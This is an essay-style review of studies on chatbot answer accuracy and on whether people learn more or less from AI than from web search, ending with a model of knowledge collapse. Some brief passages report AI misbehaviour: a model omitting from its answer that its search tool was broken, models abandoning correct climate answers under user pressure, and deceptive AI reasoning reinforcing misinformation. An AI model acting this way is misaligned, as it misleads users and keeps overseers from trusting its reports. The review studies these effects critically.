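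Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and is not typical of what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on the corrected version differ by about three percentage points. This answers the first objection but not the second, which seems fair because few people search for details as obscure as those in SimpleQA. Search Engine Land applied the error rate to all of Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year and estimated that Google may be giving tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The estimate would be right only if every search produced an overview and was as hard as a SimpleQA question.

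### News in six languages

Today's news is not in a chatbot's training data, so the chatbot has to look it up. For two weeks in February 2026, researchers asked six chatbots 150 multiple-choice questions a day, based on that day's reporting by six regional BBC services. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that the best three, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered between 93.7% and 95.6% of the questions correctly.

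All six did worst in Hindi, averaging 79.3%, compared with 89% to 91% for each of the other services. When the search failed to find the Hindi article, the chatbots tended to answer from an English page on the same broad subject. The researchers don't think they had trouble understanding Hindi. Asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, one chatbot answered 10%, using an English industry site that gave 10–12%, while the BBC Hindi article gave 7%. Because the researchers took the BBC's figures as correct, some of these errors may be disagreements between sources. Either way, a Hindi speaker who asked about a local story was more likely to get an answer based on a source from somewhere else, with little or no sign of the switch.

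The high scores also depended on well-formed, multiple-choice questions. When the chatbots had to write their own answers, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points, which would lower a score of 95% to about 78%. In another version, the researchers added one false detail to each question, as if the user had misremembered a name. Four of the chatbots had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. With the false detail, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 only 19%. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly.

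*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC and published in October 2025, gives a much worse figure. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed the answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in 14 languages. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*.

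The 45% includes answers that were poorly sourced but not necessarily false. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of answers, and major accuracy issues, including invented details and outdated information, in 20%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, which the EBU attributes largely to poor sourcing. These systems are now more than a year old, and the EBU had already seen improvements since an earlier BBC study.

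### Facts that change and subjects that are hard

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked the answers to 22 of them by hand. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes many of the answers as reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. But the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, or gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. These errors are hard to catch because a user who checks may find an old page, or a page about Scotland, that supports the answer.

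In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, researchers asked seven AI services voters' practical questions. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises a report by the broadcaster NPR, 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained an error that could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude was wrong or out of date about one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

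Scores are lower still in some specialised subjects. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. That figure may include refusals and incomplete answers, so at most 57% of the answers were false. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports that a study backed by UNESCO and University College London put the accuracy of 15 models on climate policy analysis at 33.8%. By contrast, *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a finding that ChatGPT made up only 0.6% of academic references in answers about well-established science.

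### Which rates are high enough

The table compares some of the measured rates with the break-even accuracy for three error penalties, assuming that the user would otherwise have no opinion.

| Questions and date | System | Correct | Penalty 1 (50%) | Penalty 3 (75%) | Penalty 9 (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-day news, multiple choice, February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Above | Above | Above |
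| SimpleQA questions typed into Google, February 2026 | AI Overviews (Gemini 3) | 91% | Above | Above | Just above |
| Voting procedures, October 2026 | Seven AI services together | 86.1% | Above | Above | Below |
| Same-day news in Hindi, February 2026 | Average of six chatbots | 79.3% | Above | Above | Below |
| Difficult factual questions, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, when not unsure | 69% | Above | Below | Below |
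| Voting procedures, October 2026 | Claude | About 67% | Above | Below | Below |
| News questions with a false detail, February 2026 | GPT-5 | 19% | Below | Below | Below |

People who think a false belief is about as bad as a true one is good should generally welcome these systems. Those who think a false belief is nine times as bad should believe a system only when it is right more than 90% of the time, which limits them to the best systems on fairly straightforward questions. A high penalty seems right for voting deadlines, because a wrong answer could make someone miss the chance to vote, and the seven services together are right less than 90% of the time on those questions.

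If 99.2% of GPT-5.2's claims are true, believing all of them lowers a person's score only if one false belief cancels more than 124 true ones. But many of the claims in a typical answer are things the user already knew or never needed to know. For example, most of the claims in a reply about a houseplant are true if it correctly describes the leaves, the flowers and where the plant grows but wrongly says the plant is safe for dogs.

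Averages can also hide poor accuracy on hard questions. Suppose a person asks 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, and the chatbot is right 98% of the time on the easy ones and 60% on the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 90.4%, which is above break-even for a penalty as high as 9. But even with a penalty of only 3, the easy questions add about 74 points and the hard ones take away 12, so the person would do better to leave the hard ones open. In practice the easy questions would add less, because people are most likely to know those answers already.

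### Whether users notice

Premise 2 is that users cannot tell true answers from false ones. This is too strong as a claim about every user and every answer. Stanford HAI cites survey findings that about half of US adults who get news from chatbots have seen information they believed was inaccurate, and about a third found it hard to tell what was true. But people cannot report errors they missed, and some of the answers they doubted may have been right, so the survey does not measure what share of errors people catch.

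Experiments can test whether users notice wrong answers, because the researchers know which answers are right. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers from language models and asked how confident they were that each was correct. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated how accurate the answers were. Their confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the probability the model assigned to its own answer. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

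The same researchers then changed the explanations to express more doubt when the model's internal confidence was lower. People's confidence matched the answers' accuracy more closely, and they got better at spotting wrong answers. So users miss errors partly because the usual wording doesn't convey how confident the model is. These were earlier models, and developers can change how their models express doubt. In one of OpenAI's 2026 tests, a task required a web search but the search tool was broken. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to leave this out of its answer.

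It is less certain that fluent writing itself makes AI errors persuasive. *New sources of inaccuracy* presents this as an idea that still needs testing.

Very few people open the sources that AI answers cite. The Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on a link in an AI summary in about 1% of their visits to a results page that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. Some of that difference may be due to the kinds of searches that produce summaries, but this is unlikely to explain the 1%. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*, a comment piece for Press Gazette (Reeves, 2026), describes a survey linking people's trust in AI answers to the news brands those answers name. If that link is real, a familiar name can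 make an answer more believable to readers who never check whether the article supports it.

Asking the chatbot whether it is sure is easier than opening a link, but it may not help. In the UNESCO-backed study, all 15 models eventually dropped accurate answers about climate change and agreed with false claims when users kept challenging them. If a model changes its answer under pressure whether or not it was right, the change isn't evidence that the first answer was wrong. This also weakens one of the best arguments for chatbots, that they can replace people's false beliefs with true ones. A person who firmly holds a false belief is the most likely to argue, and may come away with that belief confirmed.

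Most of this evidence supports premise 1 better than premise 2. People tend to accept AI answers without checking them, but they can somewhat tell good answers from bad. They would be better at this if chatbots sounded less sure of their weaker answers.

### The same mistake many times over

Suppose 101 people each consult a different source about a yes-or-no question, and each source is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. About twenty people will get it wrong, but the chance that most of them do is less than one in a billion, so anyone who asks the whole group and takes the majority answer will almost certainly be right. If all 101 instead ask one chatbot that is also right 80% of the time, and it gives everyone the same answer, there is a one in five chance that all of them are wrong. Each person is still 80% likely to be right, but asking the others no longer helps, because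 their answers came from the same chatbot.

Errors don't cancel out across a group when people share them, as when voters all misjudge a programme's cost in the same direction. A widely used chatbot could spread a shared error on questions where people previously had no opinion or had made different mistakes.

But chatbots don't give everyone the same answer. Full Fact found that some gave inconsistent answers from one day to the next. This means a user may get a wrong answer by asking on the wrong day, but also that two users who compare answers may discover the error. The Stanford researchers also found that different chatbots relied on quite different sources. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did, perhaps because their developers deal differently with publishers' restrictions. English Wikipedia was still among the three most-cited sites for all six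 regional services, so the chatbots share at least one large influence.

Asking several models the same question gives less protection against wrong answers than the number of models suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. So as models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but agreement between them may become weaker evidence that an answer is right.

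A developer can correct a shared error for everyone at once, which nobody can do for a million people who have each misremembered something different. But somebody has to find the error, and the correction has to reach the system. Full Fact (2026) found in August that several models gave misinformation about fake images and false claims circulating online, even after Full Fact had published articles about those images and claims.

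### Compared with web pages, friends and memory

None of these audits put the same questions to the sources people would otherwise have used, so they provide little evidence about premise 4. Other sources have high error rates too. In *Accuracy Matters* (Maier 2005), people quoted or named in American newspaper stories found errors in 61% of the local news and feature stories they checked. The EBU's journalists found a significant issue in 45% of AI answers. The two figures aren't comparable, because Maier counted small errors as well as large ones, but they do show that a strict enough reader will find fault with most sources.

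Memory is an even less reliable alternative to AI on many subjects. Hardly anyone could answer many SimpleQA questions unaided, and respondents to Gapminder's 2017 survey got fewer than one in five questions right on basic facts about the world. Someone with no better source than memory would learn a lot from an AI Overview that is right nine times in ten. Nobody seems to have measured how often friends are right about the things people now ask chatbots, and their accuracy must vary a good deal.

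Web search is the closest alternative to AI, and in the trials on political information it did no better than conversations with AI. But those participants may have looked at several pages, while a voter who wants a registration deadline needs only the local election office's page, which is very likely to be right. A voter who would have opened that page but instead believes a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten, or one time in three, is using a less reliable source, even if the chatbot answers many other questions well.

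## What people know after learning from AI answers

People can soon forget a correct answer from a chatbot, so audits of AI answers show only what people could have learned. Finding out what they did learn requires testing them. The results of these tests seem to conflict. Depending on the test, people who used chatbots knew less afterwards than people who searched the web, about the same, or, in one respect, slightly more. Some of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers measured.

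In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish between knowledge, skills and basic cognitive abilities. Knowledge is information that a person has learned and can retrieve from memory, such as the year of a treaty. A skill is something a person has learned to do, such as arithmetic, flying an aeroplane or telling a good history website from a bad one. Basic abilities, such as working memory and selective attention, are general capacities that people use in almost everything they do.

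Cash and colleagues expect skills to suffer most, because people acquire and keep skills by practising, and handing the work to an AI removes that practice. They are less worried about basic abilities. Research on brain training has found that people get better at the task they train on and at little else, so these abilities seem hard to improve or weaken. But schooling appears to change them modestly, and Cash and colleagues leave open what relying on AI for decades, or from early childhood, might do.

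Of these losses, only a loss of knowledge lowers knowledgeability directly, though a loss of skill can lower it later.

### AI summaries and web links

The largest set of experiments on what people learn from AI answers appears in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun of the University of Pennsylvania. The paper reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In most of them, people learned about a practical topic from either an AI summary or ordinary web links, then wrote advice about it for a friend.

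*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of the experiments. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden, and used either Google or ChatGPT for as long as they liked to learn how to advise them. Those with ChatGPT spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things and put less thought into their advice. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) reports that, across the experiments, ChatGPT users wrote responses that were shorter, less factual and more generic.

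One possible reason was that Google had simply shown people more. The second experiment, with 1,979 people, tested this by holding the facts constant. Everyone typed a single query about the garden, and the researchers then showed everyone the same information, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The people who read the summary still came away with shallower knowledge by the researchers' measures. Independent readers also found advice from ChatGPT users less persuasive even when the underlying facts were identical, according to Wharton's *Are We Being Deskilled by AI?*

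In the third experiment, everyone used Google to learn about leading a healthier life, but some saw the standard links and others saw an AI Overview. The results followed the same pattern as before. In the fourth, new participants rated the advice that people in the third had written, without knowing how the writers had learned about the topic. They found the advice written by the AI Overview group less informative and less helpful, and were less inclined to follow it. Later experiments produced similar results on topics that mattered to the participants personally.

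Adding links to the summary didn't fix the problem. In an experiment with about 800 people and a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources, only about one in four clicked on any of the links, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*. That is far more than the roughly 1% of visits in which Pew saw people click on a link in a Google summary, but these participants knew they were supposed to be learning.

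Melumad thinks people learn more from web search than from AI summaries because searching takes more work. Searchers have to choose links, read several pages and combine the information themselves, whereas the AI does all of this for people who read its summaries.

These experiments are good evidence that people put less effort into learning when they read a summary. They are weaker evidence that people end up knowing less, because the researchers judged depth of knowledge from what participants said they had learned and the advice they wrote, rather than from a test with right and wrong answers. A person can know a lot about tomatoes and still write a short note about them, especially when, as Hedrih points out, the pay doesn't depend on how good the note is. The ChatGPT users also spent less time, and they might have learned as much in total if they had used the time they saved to read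 about something else.

Still, if the effect on memory is real, a less accurate source can leave a person knowing more. Suppose one person reads an AI summary with 40 claims, 36 of them true, and remembers a quarter of them. Another reads web pages with 40 claims, 32 of them true, and remembers half. If both remember true and false claims equally well, the first has 9 true beliefs and 1 false one, and the second has 16 true and 4 false. The second person knows more unless the error penalty (the number of true beliefs that one false belief cancels out) is above about 2.3. So we can't tell from error rates alone whether chatbots or websites make people more knowledgeable.

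### Tests with right and wrong answers

*Learning by Chatting?* (2026) compares how well people did on a knowledge test after researching a topic with ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT group did somewhat worse (*p* = .069), but the test statistic (*t* = −1.52) implies that this *p*-value comes from a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. A two-sided test would have given about .14, so chance could easily explain the overall difference. The Google group did significantly better on two of the questions that asked people to apply or evaluate what they had learned. One asked them to interpret a nutrition label, and 57% of the ChatGPT group got it right. The results on these two questions fit Melumad's account, but two questions from a longer test are weak evidence.

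The strongest evidence against a loss of knowledge comes from *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, a set of trials by the UK AI Security Institute. In the main trial, 1,147 people in the UK rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each then researched two of these topics, chosen at random, and rated all the statements again. For the research, 584 people used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and 563 used a search engine.

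Unlike most studies of learning, this one measured belief in falsehoods as well as truths. Belief in truths rose and belief in falsehoods fell, by about the same amount with either tool. Chatbot users finished sooner, in 17.9 minutes on average compared with 19.8. In a separate study, the researchers told GPT-4o to flatter users' existing views or to argue for a randomly chosen side, and neither instruction detectably changed what people believed.

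The finding that people learned about equally from chatbots and search is less precise than it may seem. Research widened the gap between agreement with true statements and agreement with false ones by an estimated 0.26, in the units of the researchers' statistical model. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible, but the interval extends beyond that range. The trial therefore makes a large disadvantage for chatbots unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that chatbot users learned perhaps a third less than search users, or that they learned more.

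In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey report two experiments in the United States with similar results. They assigned nationally representative samples to use ChatGPT, Google or no help, and asked them about crime rates and vaccine safety. People with ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, and on most measures about as much as people with Google. Those who engaged with ChatGPT understood what they had researched better than the Google users did. This last result is less secure than the others because people who choose to engage may differ from those who don't.

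These findings may be consistent with Melumad and Yun's. The political trials asked people to judge particular statements, which a person can do after reading one clear answer. Writing advice requires people to recall what they read and organise it unprompted. Someone might recognise that a statement about immigration is false but have little to say about immigration to a friend. Melumad sees no problem with using AI for a quick factual answer, but worries about people who rely on summaries when they want to know a subject well.

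### Dialogues that weaken false beliefs

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their own choosing by about a fifth, and that the reduction was still there two months later. This surprised many psychologists, who had thought that such beliefs met social or emotional needs and that facts would do little to change them.

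Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the experiment with 2,193 US adults and tried to find out why it worked. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. An AI model restated the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100. The AI then argued against the theory in a conversation, and participants rated their confidence again. The researchers then changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

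| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **Study 1 (GPT-4, 1,290 people)** | |
| Original version | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
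| **Study 2 (GPT-5.2, 903 people)** | |
| Original version | 14.6 |
| One message from the AI, with no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 |

Removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The first study would probably have missed differences smaller than about six points, so some of the other features may matter a little. People did not have to think the AI was neutral to change their minds, and those who distrusted AI also changed theirs, though somewhat less. Costello and colleagues conclude that the AI works mainly by supplying relevant facts, and that a human with the same facts to hand might do as well. This counts against the idea that people accept AI answers only because a machine gave them.

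The correction is usually partial. In the second study, average confidence in the theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9, so the typical participant still thought it was probably true. If the theory is false, that change would reduce a person's squared error from about .65 to .43, which is still worse than the .25 of someone with no opinion. Of those who began on the "true" side of the scale, 23% ended on the "false" side.

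An AI that can talk people out of a false belief can presumably also talk them into one. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* mentions separate research in which deceptive AI reasoning strengthened belief in misinformation. AI can also mislead people without anyone intending it. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) compared a search tool based on a language model with traditional search on a task that required looking things up. When the model was right, its users were faster and made similarly accurate decisions, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. In a second experiment, colour-coded highlighting helped users detect errors and made their decisions more accurate.

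### Judging news with a chatbot and without one

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) is the study people most often cite as evidence of harm. In this four-week MIT Media Lab experiment, 67 people attended sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four. In each session, they saw four news headlines with pictures, two real and two fake, and judged whether each was real. They then discussed the same four items with a chatbot running on GPT-4o and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items on their own.

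The average gain of 21.3 percentage points with the chatbot came from participants who had started out wrong about an item. They changed their answer in 81% of conversations, while those who had started out right almost never did. Before the study, the researchers had removed the six items that their system got wrong, and they had told the chatbot to steer people towards the correct answer. The study therefore shows how people respond to a chatbot set up to give correct answers, but not how many false beliefs they would pick up from an ordinary one.

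In the paper, the well-known fall of 15 points is the difference between two tests, both taken right after a chatbot session, one in the first week and one in the fourth. Conner-Simons, in the MIT article *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, describes it instead as a decline from before the study started. A cleaner measure of lasting skill is people's score at the start of each session, before they had used the chatbot that day. By the fourth week that score had fallen by 6.8 points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, so there may have been no decline.

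Rani and colleagues suggest that the steeper fall after chatbot use came at least partly from short-term dependence or tiredness. They acknowledge that they had no comparison group doing the same task for a month without AI. Participants were paid $8 a session and may just have been bored after judging fake headlines for 40 minutes for the third time in a month. The study gives better evidence that people failed to improve than that the chatbot made them worse.

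Over the four weeks, participants' accuracy on real items barely changed, but their accuracy on fake items in the test after chatbot use fell by about 13 points every two weeks, so by the end they accepted many more falsehoods. Premise 3 describes this kind of change, although here it happened after people had stopped using the AI and not because the AI had told them anything false.

The quarter of participants who felt they were improving may have been right, since the 15-point fall is an average for all 67 people. The researchers classed another fifth as "dependency developers", who moved from relying on themselves to accepting the chatbot's guidance. These labels are rather loose, since the paper quotes one participant, P48, as an example of both this group and the "growing skeptics".

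How the chatbot replied may also matter. When it asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse during the conversation (a correlation of −.18 with accuracy on fake items) but better on their own afterwards (.29). When it gave away the answer at the start, people had tended to score lower before using it (−.31). In its summary, the Media Lab interprets this to mean that a chatbot that asks questions is better for learning than one that supplies answers.

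That may be true, but these are correlations, and the causation could run the other way. A chatbot may ask more questions of someone who is already reasoning well and give the answer sooner to someone who is struggling. The researchers also tested many strategies, and the link between guiding questions and later accuracy only just reached statistical significance (*p* = .047). Another result fits the advice badly, because people whom the chatbot asked about their confidence did much worse on their own afterwards (−.42), even though that seems like the kind of question that should help.

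### Practising with a tutor or an answer machine

A school experiment in Turkey is a better test of whether the form of the help matters, because the researchers decided who got which kind. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they divided nearly 1,000 high school students into three groups for mathematics practice. One group had GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT and would solve the problems for them. Another had GPT Tutor, which used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only the usual resources, such as the textbook.

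In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that students with GPT Base scored 48% better during practice than a control group without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% better. All the students then took an exam without AI. The GPT Base students scored 17% worse than the control group, and the GPT Tutor students scored about the same as the control group.

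The safeguards removed the harm, but the large improvement during practice led to no visible benefit on the exam. Judged by practice scores alone, both tools would have looked very successful. The exam tested a skill more than a stock of facts, so the result may not carry over to someone who asks for the year of a treaty, which takes no practice to learn.

Skills that people already have may also fade. Cash and colleagues describe a study of doctors who looked for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, the doctors found adenomas in about 28.4% of patients. In the next three months, they had the tool for only some patients, and they found adenomas in 22.4% of those they examined without it. The researchers compared records from the two periods and did not assign doctors to use or avoid AI, so other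 changes between the periods could explain some of the drop. The doctors were experienced and had presumably practiced for years before the tool arrived.

Studies of AI in formal education are more encouraging. *The calculator analogy* notes that four large meta-analyses from 2025 all linked the use of language models to moderate or large gains in achievement and knowledge. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* (2026) is a more cautious meta-analysis of randomised trials. In 12 studies with 955 participants, students who used language models as personalised learning aids scored about half a standard deviation higher on tests of theoretical knowledge, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 70th percentile.

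The results of those 12 studies varied so much that the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. Their prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, runs from a loss of 0.81 standard deviations to a gain of 1.88. Students with a syllabus, a teacher and an upcoming exam also have good reasons to remember what an AI explains, which someone on a bus who wonders about a lighthouse does not have.

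A much smaller study has had more public attention than any of these. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote short essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

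Headlines about damaged brains went well beyond the study's findings. People who do less of a task can be expected to show less brain activity during it, and that doesn't mean they have lost any ability. The memory result is more relevant, but people who can't quote sentences that ChatGPT wrote for them may still have learned something about the topic, which the quotation test doesn't measure. The study also provides little evidence about lasting effects, because only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with it.

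### When a good answer does not reach the user

In all these experiments, people at least got the information they were supposed to learn. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) showed in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* that this doesn't always happen. Doctors wrote descriptions of medical situations for the study, and 1,298 people in the UK had to say what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use.

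When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

Knowledge was lost at two points. Users often gave the chatbot incomplete information, and it mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds of conversations. Many users then failed to pick out the right condition from its suggestions, so they were shown the correct answer without coming to know it.

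The models tested are now old, and a newer one might ask better questions about a patient's symptoms. But the experiment gives a reason to distrust any estimate of what people learn that is based on a model's test score. The audits of AI answers mostly used complete, well-formed questions, while a person with a headache may not know which details matter, and so may not know what to ask.

### What these experiments leave out

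Most of the experiments tested people within minutes. Melumad and Yun's participants wrote their advice straight after learning, and the political trials measured belief at the end of a single session. People forget most of what they read, and these studies can't show whether people forget AI answers faster than web pages. The 2024 conspiracy experiments are an exception because they followed up after two months. Rani and colleagues' study lasted only one month.

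Few of the researchers counted the false beliefs that people acquired. Suppose two people each get six out of ten questions right on a test that gives no credit for blanks, but one has no opinion on the other four and the other is confidently wrong about all of them. Their scores are the same, but with an error penalty of 3, the first has 6 points and the second has −6. A test can distinguish them only if people can answer "I don't know" or rate their confidence. The political trials came closest to counting false beliefs, because they measured agreement with false statements as well as true ones. But the researchers had chosen those statements in advance, so a trial would not have detected an unrelated falsehood about immigration that someone learned from a chatbot.

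The experimenters also chose what people asked about. Comparing a chatbot with Google on an assigned topic misses whatever people pick up, true or false, from asking a chatbot questions they would not otherwise have looked into. Comparing a chatbot with no help overstates the chatbot's effect, because many people would have looked the answer up some other way.

Almost none of these studies followed a population. An average over a few hundred volunteers can't show whether people come to share the same errors, or whether those who were already well informed gain while others fall behind. To test the whole argument, researchers would have to give some people ordinary access to chatbots and keep others on their old sources for a year or more, then ask both groups about many subjects, with "I don't know" as an option. With more than a billion people already using AI, it would be hard to find enough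 volunteers for the second group.

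## Whether AI use shrinks or narrows the shared stock

According to the argument about AI answers, a society's members could become less knowledgeable even if the society kept every truth it has. Some researchers doubt that it would keep them all. They call the loss "knowledge collapse" but define it differently. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use the term for a state in which a community's general knowledge has eventually disappeared. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, uses it for a progressive narrowing of the information that people have available and think worth looking for.

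### How accurate advice could shrink the stock

Acemoglu and colleagues begin by distinguishing general knowledge, such as how a disease spreads or what a bond is, from context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms or how soon one investor will need the money. A good decision requires both, and people often learn both at once. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug gets a working system. Writing up the fix on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, would help many others but benefit the engineer very little.

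The model treats general knowledge as a community's estimate of something that keeps changing. The stock, *X*, is the precision of that estimate (one divided by its variance), so an *X* of 0 means that people have no idea. It changes from one period to the next as follows:

1/*X*ₜ₊₁ = 1/(*X*ₜ + λ*Ie*ₜ) + Σ²

In this equation, *e* is the effort each person puts into learning, *I* is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how much the world changes in each period. Effort adds to the stock, while change makes part of it out of date. The stock can therefore shrink even if no records are lost. A medical textbook, for example, can become a worse guide as new diseases and treatments appear.

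How much effort people make depends on what they get out of it themselves. In the simplest version, a task succeeds only if a person's guesses about the general state of things and about their own situation are both close enough. *G*(*X*) is the chance that the general guess is close enough. *G*(*Y*) is the same for the person's own situation, where

*Y* = *s* + *me* + *τ*.

Here *s* is what the person knows about their situation without trying, *m* is how much they learn from a unit of effort, and *τ* is the precision of the AI's advice. People increase their effort until a little more would cost as much as it gained:

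*m* · *G*(*X*) · *g*(*Y*) = *e*ᵅ⁻¹

The left side is the extra chance of success from a little more effort, where *g* is how fast *G* rises as precision improves. The right side is the extra cost of that effort, and α, which is greater than 1, determines how steeply the cost rises.

Better AI raises *Y*. Further precision helps less when a person already has plenty, so *g*(*Y*) falls and people make less effort. General knowledge encourages effort, because knowing more about medicine, for example, makes it more useful to study one's own symptoms. Once the stock starts to shrink, people therefore have another reason to make less effort, which shrinks the stock further.

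Whether the stock vanishes depends on the elasticity of effort, which is 1/(α − 1). An elasticity of 5 means that effort falls by about 5% when the reward for it falls by 1%. When the stock is very small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*², while the effort people make is proportional to *X* raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, people's effort falls faster than the effort needed as the stock shrinks, so a small stock shrinks to zero. If it is below 4, a small stock recovers, and AI of any limited accuracy can lower the stock but not wipe it out.

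Acemoglu and colleagues do not fit the model to data, so any numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the elasticity is 5, Σ² is 0.25, *s* and *m* are both 1, and the community is just large enough to hold its stock steady at 2. Introducing an AI whose advice has a precision of 1 then cuts the reward for effort by 57%, and effort falls by more than 98%.

| | Stock (*X*) | Right about the general state | Right about own situation | Right about both |
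|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2.00 | 84% | 68% | 58% |
| AI arrives | 2.00 | 84% | 84% | 71% |
| 1 period later | 1.35 | 75% | 84% | 64% |
| 2 periods later | 1.02 | 69% | 84% | 58% |
| 3 periods later | 0.82 | 63% | 84% | 53% |
| 10 periods later | 0.34 | 44% | 84% | 37% |

People make better decisions at first, because they have good advice and still have the general knowledge to use it. By the third period they do worse than before the AI arrived, and the stock eventually falls to zero. A much weaker AI, with a precision below about 0.19, would have shrunk the stock without destroying it. The stock would settle at nearly 0.5 just below that threshold but fall to zero just above it, so a community could get very little warning.

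The result is quite different if effort is less elastic. With an elasticity of 1 but the same starting stock and AI, the stock settles at about 1.5 and people are right about both things 66% of the time. They have less general knowledge than before but make better decisions. So the model does not imply that accurate AI must destroy general knowledge, although people have often described it that way.

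In the model, the AI's advice never gets worse; it becomes useless only because people lack the general knowledge to apply it. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026), an appraisal of the model, adds a loop in which the advice itself deteriorates.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in the long run, but that very accurate AI leaves them worse off. They therefore suggest that a regulator could add noise to AI advice. If the shared stock of knowledge were already dangerously low, the regulator would first suspend the advice until people had rebuilt the stock, then permanently cap the AI's accuracy at the most beneficial level. The researchers also find that pooling knowledge more effectively always helps. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the paper, gives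 public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples of ways to do this.

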